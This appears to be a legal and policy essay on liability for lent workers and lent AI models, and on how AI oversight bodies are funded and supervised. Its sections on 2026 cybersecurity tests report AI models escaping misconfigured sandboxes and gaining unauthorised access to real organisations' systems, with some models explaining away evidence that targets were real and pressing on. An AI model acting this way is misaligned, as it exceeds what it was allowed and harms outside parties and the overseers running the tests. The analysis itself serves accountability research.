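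The judges asked who had the right to control *how* the driver did the careless act. The stevedores could choose the cargo, but they had no say in how he worked the crane, and his handling of it caused the accident. The test depended on who was entitled to give him orders, whether or not anyone had given one. The judges also considered who hired the driver, who paid him and who could dismiss him. They put a heavy burden of proof on any regular employer that wants to pass responsibility to a borrower.

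According to Brightmine's *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board Ltd v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, the stevedores would have been liable if the fault had been in how they used the crane, and their contract with the board could not affect what either owed the injured man, who was not a party to it.

Under this test Larch would probably pay the hospital, because nobody at the standards body tells an expert how to enter an address. But the test suits experts badly. The Supreme Court observed that many employees have skills nobody else in the company could direct, so an employer today controls what they do but not how they do it. The court also thought that the House of Lords had, perhaps deliberately, made the test so strict that liability could hardly ever pass to the borrower.

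For about 180 years English courts assumed that only one employer could be vicariously liable for any one act. The Court of Appeal abandoned this assumption in 2005, in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd*. A contractor installing air conditioning in a factory had subcontracted the ducting to S & P Darwell, which borrowed fitters and their assistants from CAT Metalwork Services. One of the assistants crawled through a section of duct and broke part of the fire protection system, which flooded the factory. CAT employed him, but the man supervising him worked for S & P.

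Both judges held the two firms liable, but for different reasons. Lord Justice May applied the control test and found that both firms were entitled, and in theory obliged, to stop the mate from doing what he did. Lord Justice Rix doubted that control should decide the matter. He asked whether the mate was so much a part of both businesses that it was just to hold both responsible for him. Mondaq reported that each firm had to contribute 50%.

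The Supreme Court preferred Rix's test in 2012. It held a Catholic teaching order liable for abuse by its brothers at a school, although their employment contracts were with the school's managers. It was enough that the order had sent them there to carry out its own mission.

The two tests could lead to different results if an Apollo evaluator working inside OpenAI accidentally published a stranger's private data. OpenAI isn't supposed to tell her how to investigate, so under May's test Apollo would probably be liable alone. Under Rix's test, a court would also consider how far she had become part of OpenAI's business, and an independent inspector should not be part of it. The independence that makes her useful therefore tends to leave Apollo, a small nonprofit, to pay the damages. Goodfire's staff, who help OpenAI debug its training runs, look more like part of OpenAI's business, so OpenAI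 would be more likely to share the cost of their mistakes.

American courts have a similar doctrine, the *borrowed-servant rule*. A lent worker becomes the borrower's servant for a particular task if the borrower has the right to control that task and the work is the borrower's own. In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), the US Supreme Court held an oil company liable for its winch operator while he helped a stevedore load a ship. The court treated the hoisting signals from the stevedore's men as information, not orders. American states differ on whether both organisations can be liable for the same act.

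### Effective control and ultimate authority

International lawyers have debated the same problem with lent soldiers. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's 2011 articles, the act of a lent unit counts as the act of the organisation that borrowed it if that organisation exercised *effective control* over the act. The test is who in fact controlled the particular act, regardless of the formal command arrangements. The Commission thought it would be hard, by this standard, to hold the UN responsible for what national contingents did in Somalia while they took orders from their own governments.

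Article 7 covers only partial loans, in which the person still acts to some extent for the lender. If the person is fully transferred, the International Law Commission holds that the borrower alone is responsible for their conduct. The European Commission's seconded experts are close to fully transferred, since they may not take outside instructions. A peacekeeping contingent is only partially lent because its government keeps the power to discipline and prosecute its members.

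The articles also allow for an act to be attributed to both organisations at once. They are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly merely took note of them in December 2011, according to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*. Courts have still drawn on them, with mixed results.

In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights used a different test, asking whether the UN Security Council had kept *ultimate authority and control* over the NATO-led force in Kosovo and delegated only operational command. In one of the two cases, an unexploded cluster bomb had killed a boy and blinded his brother, and the family blamed France, whose troops were in charge of the area. In the other, a man complained that the force had detained him unlawfully. The court decided that the Council had kept ultimate authority and control, which made the detention an act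 of the UN. It also attributed the failure to clear the bombs to the UN. Since the UN isn't a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, the court could not hear either case.

The International Law Commission objected that ultimate control "hardly implies a role in the act in question", and said that operational control should matter more. This seems right, because the Security Council had authorised the force but didn't decide whom to detain. The UN Secretary-General also distanced himself from the ruling in 2008, when he said that the UN was responsible only to the extent that it had effective operational control.

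The court applied its own test again in several later cases. In *Al-Jedda* (2011), about a man British troops had detained in Iraq, it found Britain responsible because the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops. Both tests led to the same result because the UN was so little involved with the troops.

### The Srebrenica rulings

Dutch courts took an approach much closer to the Commission's. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area, and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. A Dutch battalion was serving there in the UN force. Thousands of people had fled to its compound, and the battalion made them leave.

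In 2008 a court in The Hague ruled that the Dutch battalion's acts were attributable only to the UN. It said the result would have been different if the Dutch authorities had told the battalion to ignore UN orders, but it found too little evidence of that. In 2011 an appeal court disagreed, in a case about three men who died after the battalion evicted them. It held the Netherlands responsible because the Dutch government could have prevented the eviction. The court therefore treated the power to stop an act as a form of control, and it said the UN and the Netherlands might both be responsible. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2013.

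A larger case, brought by relatives of the dead, ended in July 2019. The Dutch Supreme Court held that the battalion had acted unlawfully towards about 350 men who were still inside the compound, because it did not give them the choice to stay. The Bosnian Serbs would probably have found the men even if they had stayed, so the court put their chance of escaping at 10% and held the state liable for 10% of the relatives' losses.

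The 10% measures the chance of survival the men lost, not how blame was divided between the Netherlands and the UN. The relatives got nothing from the UN for the same events because Dutch courts had held that it was immune from being sued, which the European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2013.

### AI tests that reached real systems in 2026

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had targeted real outside parties during cybersecurity tests. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI supplied the models, ran the test and turned off its own safety filters, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Identifying who was behind that attack therefore did not require a theory of lent workers. In the other cases, one organisation supplied the model and another supplied the test environment.

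Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests used an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had also left off the filters and monitoring it uses for released models.

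The most serious incident exposed login details and several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic found the incidents itself by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which had caused trouble. The earliest dated from April.

A few days later, Meta confirmed a similar incident, which The Information had first reported (Fortune, 2026). A Meta model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). OpenAI also reported that its models had reached the public internet from a misconfigured Irregular environment.

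Irregular accepted that it had unintentionally provided the access and blamed human oversight, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Calcalist reported that Irregular traced the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which its engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real website. But Anthropic describes three incidents with three different scenarios, and Irregular's explanation fits only one of them well.

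In the British case, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. On 28 July, the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and it contained the problem within about an hour. It had run a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions in all. Its account, reproduced in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

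| Evaluation | Who supplied the model | Who ran the environment | Who left safeguards off | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Anthropic | Irregular | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Meta's test with Irregular | Meta | Irregular | Unclear | The Information, then Meta |
| AISI's test | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | Probably the developers, at AISI's request | AISI |

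Judges developed their tests for people. If a court treated the models as lent workers anyway, the three cases would come out differently.

Anthropic and Irregular seem to be in a similar position to the two firms in the flooded factory case. Anthropic was fairly frank in answering May's question of who should have prevented the act. It wrote that both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand, watched the logs in real time and read the records more thoroughly. Effective control was also divided, since Irregular ran the network while Anthropic controlled the model and its instructions. Anthropic could also stop the tests, and did so on the day it found the first suspicious records. A test based on ultimate authority would make Anthropic alone responsible, and would excuse Irregular for a mistake in its own environment.

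Meta's statement explained what caused the breach, but that does not determine who is liable for it. Under the Mersey Docks test, a home organisation escapes liability only if it proves that the host had the right to control how the harmful act was done. Meta might be able to prove this for the open connection, but it would be harder for the behaviour of the model, which Meta, not Irregular, had trained. An August letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) took a similar line, calling misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

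At AISI, the effective control test strongly favors holding the institute responsible, because it chose the task, opened the connection, watched the traffic and ended the runs. The argument for holding Anthropic responsible rests mostly on the 17 actions by Mythos 5, but that count is weaker evidence than it looks unless we know how often each model ran. If Mythos 5 had 100 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 20, the rates would be 17 and 10 actions per 100 runs. A test of ultimate authority would again make the developers responsible, because they can always cut off access to their models. It would do so in every evaluation of a private model, regardless of who was careless, which is a good reason not to use it.

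### A model is not an employee

Comparing lent models to lent workers has a basic flaw, because an employer is vicariously liable only if its worker has committed a wrong, and in law a model can't commit one. It has no duty of care and can't be sued. Legally, a model is closer to a crane than to its driver, although a model can act without an operator directing each step.

An injured organisation would therefore have to show that people were careless. In a *negligence* claim, it must prove that the defendant owed it a duty to take reasonable care, that the defendant failed to do so, and that the failure caused the damage. Anthropic's list of missed precautions would help prove the second point, as would its remark that Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were off limits.

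Whether a tester was careless also depends on what it could have foreseen. In April, a tester could plausibly have said that nobody expected a model to get into a third party's network. But OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and AISI began its evaluation, with live internet access, on 25 July. AISI would therefore find it harder to call the danger unforeseeable, though it did limit the damage quickly.

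A court would then have to decide whether the fault lay in the environment or the model. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it had changed its emphasis, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). In its preliminary analysis, Anthropic now also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for being reckless, meaning willing to risk real harm to complete the exercise.

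This matters for liability, because the host is usually to blame for an open connection and the developer for a reckless model. The three Claude models also responded differently. One continued after recognising that its target was real, one reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated, and the newest stopped. Anthropic rightly warned that this was not a controlled comparison. Still, if models behave differently when they reach a real system by mistake, the developer's training affects the outcome.

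Even a claimant who can prove carelessness may not recover much, because English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. If an intruder copies data but breaks nothing, the victim's main cost may be hiring consultants to check the system afterwards, and a court could well treat that as purely financial loss.

Under *product liability*, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the maker took every precaution. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive would not help a company whose systems an unreleased model had broken into during a test.

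Anthropic's new rules for outside evaluators may make some of these disputes easier to settle. Evaluators who test the cyber abilities of its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must normally use an isolated environment, check it before each evaluation, state which targets are allowed, and monitor the model continuously. An evaluator that ignores a written requirement will have trouble claiming it took reasonable care.

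The rules also increase Anthropic's exposure to liability. A developer that dictates how an evaluator must run its tests has more of the control that May looked for, and if it learns that an evaluator is breaking the rules and does nothing, an injured party will question its inaction. The rules give Anthropic a say, too, in the methods of organisations meant to examine it independently. This is acceptable for the sake of containment, as long as the same clauses don't let Anthropic decide what the evaluator may look for.

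### Indemnities and who is left to pay

Organisations that expect to share a risk often agree beforehand who will bear it. An *indemnity* is one organisation's promise to cover losses that would otherwise fall on another. After the flooded factory case, Mondaq's article advised contractors to use their contracts to pass the risk on.

Suppose Larch lends a model to a small testing firm called Rowan. The model breaks into a bookshop's website during a test and causes £1 million of damage. A court holds Larch and Rowan equally liable. Under English law, the bookshop can collect the whole sum from either of them, and they then divide the cost between themselves. Without an indemnity, each pays £500,000. If Rowan has promised to indemnify Larch, Rowan should pay the full £1 million.

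But Rowan has only £200,000. The bookshop takes that and collects the remaining £800,000 it is owed from Larch, whose indemnity turns out to be worth very little. If the court had held only Rowan liable, the bookshop would have lost that £800,000, and Larch, which could easily have paid, would have owed nothing.

Something like this nearly happened in *Hawley v Luminar Leisure*, another English case on lent workers. A nightclub doorman badly injured a customer. The security company that had supplied the doorman went into liquidation, and its insurers refused to pay. The customer could recover damages from the club because the Court of Appeal held in 2006 that it had become the doorman's temporary employer.

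A contract can also create a gap in insurance cover before anything goes wrong, even when each clause looks reasonable. Larch may insist that Rowan is responsible for keeping the model contained, while Rowan accepts no responsibility for anything the model does. Larch then buys no insurance against a failed environment, and Rowan buys none against a misbehaving model, so neither policy covers a model that gets out through a badly configured environment. The bookshop signed neither contract, so neither clause defeats its claim. But it still has to find out which organisation was careless, using records that both may treat as confidential.

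A victim who has a contract with someone in the chain is much better off. The main contractor at the flooded factory accepted liability under its contract with the owner and then sought an indemnity, according to Estates Gazette's *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others*. The owner could therefore claim without first working out who was in charge of the fitter's mate. The organisations that Claude broke into had no such contract with Anthropic or Irregular.

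The British government can generally be sued in British courts for its staff's negligence, but a foreign company harmed by AISI's testers might find it difficult to sue in its own country. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim against Ethiopia over spyware on a US resident's computer, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad.

The UN's standard agreement with countries that lend it troops offers a better model. The UN pays outsiders whom the troops injure, and can then recover the money from the lending country if the troops acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The injured person deals with one organisation and doesn't have to prove who gave which order. The UN's legal immunity makes this commitment to pay much weaker in practice, but AI companies have no such immunity.

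In its July disclosure Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude for engineers, and it avoided a public quarrel with Irregular, but it is not an offer to pay. Anthropic also said it was working with two of the affected organisations to repair the damage, but did not mention compensation.

### Telling the people affected

An organisation can't claim compensation for an intrusion it doesn't know about. When Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, it reached two, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident was by then about three months old. Without Anthropic's review, these organisations might never have learned that a model had been inside their systems, or whom to ask about it.

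In its later account, Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. A professor who spoke to The Record pointed out that this sentence covered only Irregular's customers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and not the outsiders whose systems the models had entered. He thought it was probably true but could mislead readers because of where it appeared.

The law did little to force these disclosures. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the July incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them. That is a fair description of the Anthropic incidents, but it is slightly too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face itself detected and announced five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress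 that would license independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety. Senator Blunt Rochester asked more directly for federal disclosure obligations in her letter.

Existing reporting duties fit these events poorly. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably leaves out a test that exposed a company's database. The reports also go to the state's emergency office, not the victim. European data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data. But that duty falls on the organisation that held the data, and begins only when it learns of the breach.

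Other evaluators need warnings too. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. AISI began its evaluation, which included Mythos 5, on 25 July. According to its published timeline, Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The timeline includes no warning to AISI. A warning on 24 July might have persuaded AISI to wait a week, or it might have changed nothing, since AISI had given the models internet access deliberately.

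A developer and an evaluator could close most of these gaps in the loan contract. They could agree which of them will pay any injured outsider first, require that party to carry enough insurance, and divide the cost afterwards. The developer is the natural choice when the evaluator is a small nonprofit. They could also promise to tell an affected organisation within three days of discovering an intrusion, warn everyone else who is testing the same model, and keep the records until any claim is over. English law lets a contract give outsiders the right to enforce a promise made for their benefit, so the loan contract could include that right. Otherwise the bookshop would have to rely on Larch and Rowan to enforce the promise against each other.

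## Who pays for and supervises the oversight body

Like the bookshop, the public has no contract with an oversight body or with the companies that lend to it. Suppose a standards body has 100 staff, and Larch has lent it 30 of them and most of its compute. The body's charter makes it accountable to the public and free to publish whatever it finds. But when a test of Larch's model goes badly, the director has a good reason to delay publishing the result, because Larch can take back its staff and chips within days. In practice the body answers to Larch rather than to the public, which has no staff or compute to withdraw.

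The strength of this pull depends on who funds the body, who appoints its leaders and who can inspect its work. Funders, including those who lend staff or compute, can threaten to withdraw their support. Whoever appoints the leaders can choose people who will comply without being threatened. Inspection matters because neither the accounts nor the published reports would show that a director had quietly dropped a test, so only someone entitled to read the unpublished results would notice.

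Deciding who pays for an oversight body doesn't settle who supervises it. American taxpayers fund the US government's testing centre, but Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced its original choice of director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The director therefore has good reason to consider what the White House wants, even though no company pays the salary.

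### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay inspectors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, much as Anthropic chose and pays Faculty.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 randomly chosen plants under the new system and left the other 240 under the old one, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that organised the study.

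Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant. A second team repeated the measurements at some of the plants with the same technology and procedures, and the researchers compared the two sets of readings. In the second year, auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

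Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was about 59%. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less common. Plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations of the readings across plants. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

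The experiment can't show that auditors tell the truth simply because their subjects stop paying them, since all 233 plants in the new system got every change together. Auditors no longer had to please the plants, but they also knew that someone might repeat their measurements, and they later earned more for accurate ones. The fear of being caught may explain the entire effect, in which case plants could have kept paying their auditors without much harm.

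Fully separating the effects of the four changes would have meant testing all 16 combinations, with only about 30 plants in each. Comparing the first year with the second doesn't isolate the bonus's effect either, because by the second year the auditors had also had a year to learn how strict the checks were.

The repeated measurements would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney a few weeks later, but it could repeat a test of Larch's unreleased model only if Larch lent access again. An evaluator who knows that nobody else will get that access has less reason to fear being caught in a false report than an auditor in Surat did.

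Gujarat also had a regulator that received the audit reports and could punish plants based on them, which is probably why honest audits reduced pollution. If the auditors had reported only to the plants' owners, more accurate readings might have changed very little.

### Free staff at the United Nations

In the 1990s, governments were lending the UN staff at no charge, and the UN had to decide how much of this help it could accept. It called these staff *gratis personnel*. Many were military officers at the peacekeeping department in New York, which had too few posts of its own for the missions member states kept giving it.

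In March 1997, the General Assembly's budget committee debated the use of staff "provided to the United Nations by governments and other entities" (United Nations press release, 1997). A Dutch diplomat speaking for the European Union, whose members were among the lenders, defended the practice. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, the diplomat said that such contributions generally responded to the Assembly's own requests and that several of its resolutions had encouraged them.

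Developing countries had a strong objection to the practice, because most of them couldn't afford to pay an officer's salary in New York, and so it gave rich countries extra staff in a department that directed everyone's troops. The practice also bypassed the UN's ordinary staff rules, which bar staff from taking instructions from governments and call for recruiting them from as many countries as possible.

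On 15 September 1997 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to restrict the UN's use of staff lent free by governments and other entities. Under *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (UN General Assembly, 1997), the UN should not seek free staff for financial reasons or use them in place of staff recruited for authorised posts. It could borrow most such personnel only for very specialised functions, if it lacked the expertise and the Assembly had already approved a budget, or temporarily for urgent work on new or expanded mandates. According to another United Nations (1997) press release, the Secretary-General was to phase out the rest.

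The decision removed a channel of influence, but the lent officers had been doing necessary work. In 2000 a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi found that 32 officers at headquarters were providing military planning and guidance for 27,000 troops in the field. The decision was only partly to blame for this shortage, because member states could have paid for more posts when the lent officers left and at first didn't. An oversight body that sends lent staff home needs money to replace them in the same year.

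A rule against borrowing for financial reasons would prevent much of the lending to AI oversight bodies, which often borrow because they can't match the companies' pay or buy enough chips. The exception for specialised expertise would then allow much of it, since few people outside the companies know how the newest models work. The most useful part of the UN's rule may be that a body has its own approved budget before it borrows anyone, so its lenders supplement the work and can't so easily end it.

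The UN General Assembly later asked for a report every two years on each group of staff provided free of charge, including their nationality, length of service, department and functions. An AI standards body could publish the same list with home company in place of nationality. This would cost almost nothing and would fill the gap that the Institute for Government found in British records of secondments.

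### Whether companies should pay their evaluators

AI evaluators disagree about taking money from AI companies. A group of them wrote in an open letter that an evaluator embedded in a company should have no other major commercial dealings with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This objection most obviously applies to Accenture, Faculty's parent, which already sells services based on Anthropic's models and which Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluation. Anthropic concedes that there are no settled standards for funding such work, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

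The letter's objection covers only other business, so an evaluator could still charge for the evaluation itself. METR goes further and takes no payment from AI companies, including OpenAI, or from their employees, but it admits that this doesn't make it fully independent. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

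METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid too, yet Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Refusing the fee removes one way the company could influence METR, but Anthropic still decides whether METR gets access to the next model.

The argument for accepting company money is that unpaid work can't grow enough to do the job. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, which campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. More money would let an evaluator keep a team ready, but it wouldn't make Larch give earlier notice.

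The money needed depends on whether the evaluator has to pay for compute. Suppose six companies each release four important models a year, and a thorough evaluation takes six people six months. That is 72 person-years of work, which would total £18 million a year at £250,000 per person, including overheads. A few foundations could pay that indefinitely. Large-scale testing would need more money because it also requires compute. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in July that the money for an oversight body would have to be substantial and come mostly from industry, partly to pay for compute (as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The objection to unpaid evaluation is therefore fairly weak if the evaluator only has to pay salaries, but much stronger if it also has to pay for compute.

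The usual compromise is a pool that companies pay into, with someone they don't control deciding which evaluator gets the money and which company it examines. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of £5 million, of which £3 million comes directly from Larch. If a damaging report has a 50% chance of making Larch stop paying, the report has an expected cost to the evaluator of £1.5 million. If six companies instead each pay £10 million into a pool that covers the evaluator's whole budget, and the pool responds to Larch's departure by cutting every grant by a sixth, the evaluator loses about £830,000 when Larch leaves. The expected cost of the report is then about £420,000, or zero if the law requires Larch to keep paying.

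A pool doesn't protect findings that all six companies dislike. If an evaluator discovered that every company's monitoring had the same flaw, and that fixing it would delay every release by three months, all the contributors would have the same reason to complain. The pool also can't lend Larch's model, so the evaluator would still depend on Larch for that.

### Hassabis's proposal and the record of FINRA

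In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American body that would test the most advanced models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

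Industry would pay for the proposed body. Most board members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and they would serve alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The body would answer to the US government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

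Accounts differ on how long the body would have. Axios reports up to 30 days before release, while Kahn says at least 30 days. Thirty days include about 21 working days, so Kahn's minimum would just about meet the 20 working days that AEF-1, some evaluators' own standard, treats as often necessary. The Axios version sets no minimum, so the body could get much less time.

The idea won support unusually quickly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, saw merit in it. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body under the SEC. The SEC has long experience supervising a self-regulator but none testing AI models. Congress gave the SEC its powers over self-regulators to protect investors, so the agency would probably need a new law to supervise a body that looks for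 biological weapons risks.

FINRA's record is mixed. Senator Elizabeth Warren has often accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said that its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG isn't a neutral judge, because it advises law firms that handle securities disputes, but it is still strange that FINRA went a year without using a power it had asked for.

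FINRA's rules already require public members to outnumber industry members on its board, so an independent majority evidently doesn't guarantee a tough regulator. A board that meets a few times a year depends on its staff for information, as the home organisation does in Aghion and Tirole's model. Those staff may hope to work for the firms they inspect.

But FINRA has an advantage that the AI body would lack at first. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker who resents an investigation can't stop paying. An AI company could do so during the voluntary phase. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. He is right to ask for one, since the companies' influence over the body would be greatest while it was deciding what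 counts as a passing grade.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic would give the power to a government agency, similar to the FAA, that could block unsafe models. That would make it clearer who is in charge. But the FAA let Boeing's employees do part of its certification work because they knew the aircraft better than its own staff, and a new AI agency would be tempted to rely on AI companies' employees in the same way.

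### The standards authority that companies are planning

By September the plan no longer included the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to create a standards body on their own, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a body based on Hassabis's idea.

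The companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest account, relays information from The Information's sources and adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

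The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members doubted that the US testing centre had the resources to do enough, but nobody had settled how the centre and the authority would divide the work. Nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers either.

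The power to certify auditors may be the authority's most important one. A company can already refuse access to an evaluator it dislikes. If the authority also decided who qualifies as an auditor, three companies acting together could keep such an evaluator out of the entire market. They could also use the power to exclude firms that sell lenient audits, which is presumably what they intend.

The working group was considering well-known people for the top jobs, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and two former White House technology advisers, Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US testing centre. The group hadn't yet approached some of these people.

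Several of these candidates could probably stand up to a chief executive. But the companies' working group is choosing them, and the reports don't explain who would choose their successors or who could dismiss them. A first director's strong reputation is a weak safeguard if three companies can decline to renew the contract after an unfavorable report. The working group's members are also unnamed, though they very likely include company staff. Companies that design the body that will oversee them will probably give it initial rules they find comfortable.

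Competitors have a separate complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest in the matter, but a standards body run by the market leaders could set rules that only they can afford to follow. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but might have to meet the authority's standards later if their models became capable enough.

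The government may yet resume a role in oversight. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October the White House set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who may permit industry leaders to create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Permitting such an organisation would involve the government much less than supervising it. The SEC can inspect FINRA's files, reject its rules and overturn its penalties, but the companies' plan has no equivalent supervision.

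### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the accord that OpenAI later cited in support of its embedded assessments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the accord's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The accord is one page long. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", so nobody can sue a company for ignoring them. Zuckerberg called the accord a start and said boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite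 on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026).

On 3 December the task force and the companies set the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the deadlines cover four central goals of the accord, which Semafor calls nonbinding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the details.

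| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor, among other things, whether models reach systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its own board meet to review compliance |

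The first deadline left 28 days to hire an auditor. That should be easy for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have outside evaluators, but a company without them would have little time to negotiate what the auditor is allowed to see. The auditor could then be bound by terms that nobody had considered carefully.

Each company's committee is part of its own board, so the accord creates no common supervisor. Independent directors are still worth having because they don't report to the chief executive. Listed companies have long used committees of this kind to receive their financial auditors' reports. But the directors' legal duty is mainly to the company and its shareholders, and a director who thought a finding would ruin a product launch might sincerely believe that staying silent was in the company's interest.

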